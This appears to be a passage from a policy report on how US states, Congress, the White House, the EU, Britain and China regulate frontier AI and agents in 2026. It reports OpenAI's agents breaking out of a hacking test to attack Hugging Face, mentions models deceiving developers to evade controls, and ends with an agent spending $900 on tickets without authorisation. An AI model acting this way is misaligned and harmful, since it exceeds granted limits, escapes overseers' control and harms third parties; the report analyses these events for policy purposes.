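In a company post, OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, but did not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it.

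Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies might find it hard to agree. The International Bar Association reported that, in the same month, Altman said OpenAI would welcome safety requirements for frontier developers and Amodei said development needed to slow down. Anthropic distinguishes between slowing down within one company, which it says it has done, and slowing the whole field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate and check on one another. The September White House accord lacks binding enforcement, so it leaves the free-riding problem largely unsolved.

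Some of the weakened pause pledges now depend explicitly on what rivals do, which supports the companies' explanation. Anthropic's report that it was producing training environments faster than it could check them in the spring also fits that explanation, though Anthropic doesn't blame competition.

Competition is a less convincing explanation for the July incident. OpenAI already had monitors and stronger safeguards it could have used in its tests, and it made monitoring compulsory for such tests within weeks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some work without waiting for rivals. Those pauses lasted only weeks, though, and a company that can tolerate a delay of a few weeks may not be able to tolerate one of a year. OpenAI also had constraints other than safety at the time. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting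 new subscribers to its $200 plan.

A company has an interest in blaming competition, because this makes its own choices look unavoidable. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. A company risks little by calling for rules in general, so its position on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants.

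## How governments have responded to failures of AI self-governance

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By early December, four and a half months later, Congress had not passed a law in response. This is too early to count against the prediction that failure leads to law, because the fastest case in other industries, offshore drilling, took six months. American AI developers face some binding rules, but most came before July.

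### Which rules came before the July incidents

| Date | Event | Binding on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, on frontier developers | Yes |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | No, it directs federal agencies |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Yes |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on reviewing new models | Voluntary on paper |
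| June 2026 | The government puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315, an audit law | Yes |
| 11–21 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI discloses its role | |
| 23 July 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act and unveil a "kill switch" bill | Not unless Congress passes them |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | No |
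| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Depends on the court |
| 3 December 2026 | The six companies agree on deadlines, and Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act | No |

The three state laws can't be responses to the July incidents. Illinois's SB 315 came closest in time, but legislators passed it in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the governor signed it ten days before Hugging Face reported an intrusion.

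The states may have been reacting to less visible failures, such as the vagueness of the 2023 White House commitments. But the laws that passed drew considerably on what companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Electricity regulation also built on industry practice, but it came only after a blackout.

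In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was therefore not a response to the Hugging Face attack, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The "kill switch" bill has a stronger link to the attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled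 after OpenAI hack*, presents it as a reaction to the incident, although its sponsors may have written much of it earlier, since two days is little time to draft a bill.

The incidents changed what some members of Congress were asking for. On 16 September, ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders about the "warning shots" and asked them to advance pending bills, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). This fits the prediction's second premise, that visible failure creates demand for law. The third premise, that legislatures act on that demand, remains unproven at the federal level.

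### What six companies promised the White House

The first national response was another voluntary agreement. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) met Trump and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan with four main parts:

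1. Each company adopts internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. The staff who oversee models get enough authority to stop them from hacking into systems.
3. Outsiders assess the company's work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews reports on its progress.

The agreement has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start".

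The White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the agreement. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the SEC. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But in October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

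*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Without a statute to back it, such a body would be closer to NERC before 2005 than to FINRA.

The original agreement had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to convene the independent board committee.

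These deadlines make the promises easier to check than those made in 2023. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have plainly missed a commitment. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they must be in place a month before the standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company meets a weak one. The companies will choose and presumably pay their auditors, which was part of the problem with Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron.

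An agreement this broad should weaken demand for a law if the findings of Malhotra and colleagues apply to AI. There is little sign of this in Congress, where members proposed stronger bills after September than before. The agreement may have influenced the president more, but this is hard to tell because he already opposed a federal law.

### Whether the government already approves new models

Executive Order 14409 required the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the agencies then had to design a voluntary process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to need review. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the review can last up to 30 days and that the order expressly creates no compulsory licence.

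Events in June made the process look much less voluntary. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could use the newest models, but a White House official said it does not give approvals for private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of CNBC's report).

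The official's denial may be narrowly true, since a company can ask for advice and follow it without anyone issuing an approval. But a developer that has seen a rival temporarily lose its product has good reason to follow the advice, so in practice the government can delay or limit the release of at least some leading models. It is unclear whether every leading model needs the government's consent, because the White House finished the detailed framework in August and kept it private, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in mid-October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. According to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, it would exempt cheaper models that anyone can download.

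The legal authority is weak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order relies on no statute that would support compulsory licensing, and expects courts would quickly block a permit scheme that lacked one. Export controls rest on a statute, but they govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and Congress did not design them to judge whether a model is safe. Here they serve mainly as a threat that makes companies accept the voluntary review.

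This arrangement is the best support so far for the claim that imposed rules are worse than industry standards. Companies can't read the rules and can't easily appeal. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than a formal one, because its informality makes decisions hard to trace or dispute. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, also objects to the secrecy and wants Congress to set clear procedures in law. Some people in the industry would even prefer to return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). But these critics prefer published law to secret official discretion, so their complaints count against the way this government has imposed rules and much less against statutes.

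The episode also fits the prediction poorly. The June controls came before the Hugging Face attack, and the process that led to them began in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic had restrained itself by giving Mythos only to a few partners, but the government stepped in anyway because of what the models could do.

Trump says he relies on the companies because models are "very complex" and it is hard for outsiders to "get into" them. This is the familiar argument that officials know less than engineers, and it fits poorly with his administration's practice of deciding which organisations may use the most powerful models.

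### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues find that the bills share a basic structure. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Trahan, a Democrat |
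| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The government, whose approval every covered model needs before release | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

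The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended things to third parties. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require people to stay involved in AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

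Testing before internal use matters because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had not been released. A rule that covered only releases, such as the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, would not have applied to it. Even the SAFE AI Act might not have prevented the attack, since the agents broke out while OpenAI was testing them. However, evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the warning signs in May and early July, and the threat of liability might have made the company extend its monitoring to those tests sooner.

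The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is quicker, giving officials 180 days to write the rules and large developers a year to comply.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is also designed to be flexible, so that it doesn't go out of date. It requires officials to review the requirements for companies' safety frameworks at least once a year. Outside evaluators need a federal licence, must prove that they are independent of the industry, and lose the licence if new technology makes their methods obsolete.

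The July text is rigid elsewhere. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so each year a dangerous model becomes more likely to fall below the threshold, and only Congress could correct that. The complaint that statutes change more slowly than technology is fair here, though the drafters could fix the problem by letting officials lower the threshold too.

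### Federal preemption and the chances of a law

The bills' treatment of state law changed a great deal in six months. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought it could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the Washington Examiner reported that California's and Illinois's laws would survive. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, including nearly as many Republicans as Democrats, asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

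LawAI, a research institute, opposed the draft as written but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be a good first step. All three December bills leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

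In September, Senate Republican leaders John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. They disagreed about who should test the models and had not published the bill's text, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

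Several things favour a federal law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and both Schiff and Trahan are Democrats. The largest developers say they want rules, and the original FRONTIER Act won endorsements from safety groups and parts of the industry. Drafts are ready, which was an important condition in electricity, auditing and offshore drilling. Schiff regards self-regulation as a proven failure, citing social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

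The obstacles are at least as large. Trump opposes a federal law, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor, far short of the support it would need. All three bills also lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original FRONTIER Act had gone no further than committee.

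Federal preemption makes a compromise harder. Overriding state laws is the main thing a federal bill can offer to companies that dislike following several sets of rules, and to Republicans who want less regulation. Many Democrats and state officials will not accept it. Dropping preemption wins them over but gives the industry less reason to support the bill. The same dispute has helped block a general privacy law for years.

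Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has offered another reason for delay. Duball reports that he said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations that the House's own AI task force published in December 2024, less than two years earlier. This supports the claim that detailed rules age quickly. But a legislature that waits for the technology to settle may wait indefinitely, and a law can leave the details to a regulator who updates them.

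No federal agency has clear authority to act alone, and the July incidents did far less visible damage than Enron's collapse or the Deepwater Horizon explosion. A federal law before 2029 is therefore possible but seems to require either a bargain over state laws that Trump would sign or a much worse accident. A company that treats such a law as certain is probably mistaken. Even without one, companies are not free from regulation, because they already face three state laws and an administration willing to use export controls.

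### The objection that large companies want rules for their own benefit

David Sacks complains of regulatory capture, saying that large developers want expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. Fixed costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $5 million audit (an invented figure) would take 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million a year and 0.05 percent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

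Legislators can largely avoid this by exempting small companies. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the main duties would fall only on a developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Licensed evaluators would assess only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A firm that adapts a model for dentists would be exempt. The duties could still burden a well-funded challenger with few customers, but a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit.

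On 16 October, Politico published a leaked copy of an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or official standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, much as credit-rating agencies competed for banks' business before the financial crisis.

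The draft would also make it difficult to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not mention the harm of releasing the model. The draft would override the three state laws, and it would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

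Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill offers a rare look at what a well-informed company writes when it drafts a law for itself, and it is in some ways more rigid than the legislators' version. Engineers' knowledge improved the technical sections. Hashim, whose newsletter favours strong regulation, credits the draft with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The company's interests seem to have shaped the enforcement provisions. Anthropic had just been through the export controls, which may explain why it wanted a court to check the government's power. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

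There is good reason to suspect that companies seek laws that suit them. Such a law may be a weak one that blocks stricter rules, and it would mainly harm the public. It is therefore better to judge a bill by its text than by who supports it.

### Lawsuits as a way to impose duties

Courts can require more care from companies without waiting for Congress. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI also faces a class action in San Francisco. According to Duball, the plaintiffs say the break-in violated California's law against unauthorised computer access and argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company.

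If a court agrees, every developer will know it may have to pay for harm its agents do to strangers. A settlement could go further and commit OpenAI to specific safeguards, enforced by a judge. The settlement would bind only OpenAI, but its rivals would have reason to copy the safeguards in case they were sued next. A lawsuit can therefore produce something like an industry standard backed by penalties.

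Lawsuits also bring out information, which in Volden and Wiseman's model is part of how they make companies take care. Each side can demand the other's internal documents, so a trial could show whether OpenAI ignored warnings. The New York Times has already reported, based on company emails, that staff raised security concerns months before the attack.

The threat of lawsuits is already large enough that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share sale, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws would apply. A statute can tell a developer in advance what it must do, but if the rules come from court decisions, the developer may not learn what counts as reasonable care until years after an accident. Judges and juries also know less about AI than a specialised regulator would, and they see only the cases that somebody brings. The liability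 section of the SAFE AI Act would remove some of this uncertainty by making developers responsible for their models' unintended acts against others.

Lawsuits are a poor deterrent against the worst risks. A company can't pay more in fines or damages than it owns, so a developer has little extra financial reason to prevent a disaster ten times as costly as one that would bankrupt it. Steamboat owners in the 1840s who couldn't pay damages were in a similar position.

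### The European Union, Britain and China

Lawmakers outside the United States also wrote their main binding rules without waiting for a disaster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were late. Industry experts sit on the committees that write those standards, but their involvement did not speed up the law.

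In Britain, by contrast, the government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. It relied instead on the AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' agreement. One of those tests led to an incident in July 2026.

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government if they offer the public a service that can influence opinion. The rules came more from the state's wish to control what people read than from any failure by companies to govern themselves.

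The EU and China regulated AI without waiting for self-governance to fail, and California, New York and Illinois did the same on a smaller scale. Whether a government regulates seems to depend more on its political system and its general attitude to technology companies than on how well those companies have behaved. Good conduct at home may therefore do little to change the rules a developer faces when it sells agents abroad.

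## How well existing laws and industry standards fit AI agents

California, New York and Illinois wrote their AI laws with catastrophes in mind, and the EU proposed its AI Act before agents were in wide use. Engineers have since written technical standards specifically for agents, but nobody has to follow them. Comparing the texts can show which hazards each one covers and whom it binds, but not how much harm any of them prevents, because most of the legal duties are less than a year old or haven't taken effect.

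### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to METR (2026), it applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of models. It must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

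New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this and take effect on 1 January 2027. Both shorten the 15 days to 72 hours. New York requires more detailed frameworks, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

These laws make each company's published framework binding. If a developer writes that it will test every model before release and then ships one untested, California can fine it up to $1 million. The White House commitments of 2023 carried no penalty for the same conduct. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability the state can enforce.

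But each company writes its own framework. SB 53 lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as security and the use of outside evaluators, but doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore let developers drop pledges to pause dangerous work, as some already have, as long as they did so openly.

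Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, conceded that it "does a little, not enough".

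Illinois's audit partly meets this objection. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't tie the fee to the findings. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These safeguards are better than those the accounting profession's peer reviews had before Enron. However, METR points out that the auditor checks only whether the developer followed the required procedures, and doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe. The outside certificates in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar limit, and they had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents.

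The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.03 percent of a year's sales, and publicity from a violation would probably cost it more.

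### Which incidents are serious enough

The state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out on its own, or a model escaping control. Several of these categories fit agents well because they involve actions, such as theft, that a chatbot can't take. But the casualty and damage thresholds exclude nearly everything agents have done so far.

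A developer might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument that it would is that SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were in a test of hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either side.

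The size limits also leave gaps. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further laws might then be needed (California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025)). This may happen sooner than a count of training operations suggests, because a developer can get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times, or use tools and memory. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations but might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more work in use. That model's training would use one hundredth of the American threshold and one tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

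### The case for starting with disclosure

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence and allows officials to check it. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules.

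The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a free-market position. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. CSIS also sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts following the three laws.

This case depends on the means to verify what companies disclose and a quick way to act on what officials learn, and California hasn't fully provided either. Ziosi and the other contributors say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general make rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), but the final version only has the state's Department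 of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, so every important correction needs a new statute.

Newsom proposed such a correction on 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after signing SB 53. It would add minimum safety standards, compulsory outside oversight, a limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and an emergency power to shut AI down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Supporters of disclosure can take this as a sign that their approach works, since a modest law is leading to a stronger one. But it's doubtful how much SB 53 contributed, because much of the evidence that made the risks vivid came from Hugging Face's public report and OpenAI's own account.

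The three states let a developer meet some of its state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Such a standard could replace parts of all three state laws without another vote in any of the legislatures.

### How the EU relies on private standards

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. The rules for a system depend mainly on what it is for, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it suitably accurate, and design it so that people can oversee it.

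The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks private standards bodies to write. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. A joint committee of two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the AI standards. Gardhouse and colleagues report that its members come largely from industry, and that few academics or campaign groups take part, often because they lack the money or don't know they can. If the process fails, the Commission can write binding specifications itself.

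The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and in mid-2026 it still didn't expect them until the last quarter of the year. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

For general-purpose models, the EU had independent experts lead the drafting of a voluntary code of practice instead of waiting for formal standards, which would have taken too long. The drafting involved more than a thousand participants and took nine months. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

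The code was drafted in nine months through a process organised by a public authority, while the committee working on the harmonised standards, made up mainly of industry experts, needed more than three years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the standards cover many more products and the code leaves more to each company's judgement. Still, it's a strong counterexample to the idea that industry standards adapt faster than anything a government can produce.

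The code also requires more than the state laws. A developer must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and hold back any model that exceeds that level. It should bring in outside evaluators for new frontier models, and the code recommends giving them at least 20 working days of access. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

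An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the code's category of a serious breach fairly easily. But the model mainly responsible was internal, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they go on sale. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had no duty to report the attack.

### What the AI Act misses about agents

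Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the challenges agents pose mainly concern "regulatory fit" rather than "regulatory scope". The Act applies to most agents, but its drafters imagined a product with a known purpose and risks that a company could assess before selling it.

General-purpose agents are hard to classify under the EU AI Act because they have no single purpose. In a 2023 study, before the Act was final, experts couldn't settle the risk category of nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. Agents add harder cases. For example, an agent that trains new employees might or might not count as vocational education, which is high-risk. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would be high-risk unless its maker clearly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the maker's other materials showed that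 such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

The accuracy requirement is also hard to apply. A company can measure how often a system recognises a face correctly, but there may be no correct answer when an agent divides a limited housing budget among families. The technical standard on accuracy describes how to measure it but does not set a minimum level.

The Act's human oversight rules require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. Companies that use a system must assign competent people to oversee it, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear requirement that they adopt all the oversight measures its maker specifies. A stop button works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which doesn't exist once the agent has sent an email.

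Responsibility for an agent is also divided among companies. An agent may use a payment tool from one company and a calendar tool from another, and the makers of those tools often fall outside the Act's main categories. The seller of a high-risk agent has to sign contracts with them to get the information it needs.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to enforce the rules. It had 125 employees in late 2025 across six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. METR, which focuses on the risks of agents built on frontier models, had 30. The office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR.

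These criticisms are based on the text of the Act, since nobody has yet had to follow its high-risk rules. Gardhouse and colleagues are more positive about the code of practice. The code requires developers to test models with tools attached, as an agent would use them, and to consider whether agents might collude. It therefore fits agents better than the older parts of the Act, although it deals only with the most serious risks.

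### Britain's rules about outcomes

Britain has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators. Since 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has applied a "Consumer Duty" in retail finance, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. The duty applies whether an employee or an AI agent deals with the customer, so the FCA did not have to rewrite it for agents. The FCA said in 2025 that it had no plans for separate AI rules.

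The FCA's guidance softens this duty. The FCA asks whether a firm acted reasonably, given what it knew or should have known at the time, and doesn't require it to guarantee that every customer does well. This is fair to a careful firm that has bad luck, but the judgment again depends on what the firm could foresee.

Reed and colleagues argue that agents make responsibility much harder to assign. Regulators assume that the people they hold responsible know the risks and can control them, but a bank that buys an agent may be unable to do either. The FCA's 2026 Mills Review accepts that regulators may struggle to identify who was responsible for a decision that AI made.

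Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also extend regulation to the developers and other suppliers that helped create the risk. Microsoft funded their work, though regulating suppliers is unlikely to serve its interests. Reed and colleagues contrast agents with self-driving vehicles, for which Britain passed a law in 2024 that includes something like a driving test for the vehicle. That works for a machine with one job, but a general-purpose agent would need a different test for each thing it might do.

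The FCA can revise guidance without waiting for Parliament, which helps it keep up with technology. But firms often treat guidance as a list of steps to follow, and they can gradually come to focus on paperwork instead of the outcomes a rule requires.

### Protocols and voluntary frameworks

The most widely used industry standard for agents is probably the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. It gives agents a common way to connect to tools. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it within months, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation in December 2025.

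MCP's first version had no standard method for checking whether an agent was allowed to use a remote service. A revision four months later added one, and two more revisions followed by November 2025. Advocates of industry standards have this kind of speed in mind. But MCP's safety provisions are mostly recommendations. A person should always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, but the protocol can't force an app to ask for permission. A tool's maker can label it as destructive, but apps are supposed to distrust such labels unless they trust the maker.

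Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, is designed for purchases made by AI agents. The customer digitally signs either the exact basket of goods or instructions such as a price limit and a deadline. The shop and the card company can then check what the customer authorised.

Governments have also written voluntary standards. In early 2026 NIST began an initiative on agents that covers security and how to establish an agent's identity and permissions. In January 2026 Singapore published a framework for agentic AI that advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data, make specific people accountable for it, and require human approval before high-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions. The framework is clearer about everyday hazards than the state laws or the AI Act, but companies don't have to follow it.

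Even without a law, companies will probably build some of the systems that agents need. Every developer benefits if its agents can connect to more services, which explains why MCP spread quickly. Card companies and shops lose money when customers dispute payments, so they have reason to pay for proof of what a customer approved.

Developers have less reason to build systems that mainly protect strangers. If an agent floods a small charity with emails, a register identifying the agent's owner would help the charity, but the agent's developer would gain little from running one. A shared database of incidents has the same problem, because the company that reports an incident suffers the bad publicity while its rivals learn from the report. This fits the pattern in the chemical industry, where self-governance may have reduced accidents but not pollution.

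*Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. But they work reliably only if the company running the model cooperates, and a user who can retrain a model can remove the controls inside it. Voluntary standards are weakest against companies that won't cooperate and users who remove the controls.

### One unauthorised purchase

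Suppose a woman asks an agent to look for concert tickets and email her the options. The agent can read and send her email, and it has her card details. A friend emails her, "Grab two if you see any." The agent takes this as permission and spends $900 on two nonrefundable tickets. A small company sells the agent, which runs on a large developer's model.

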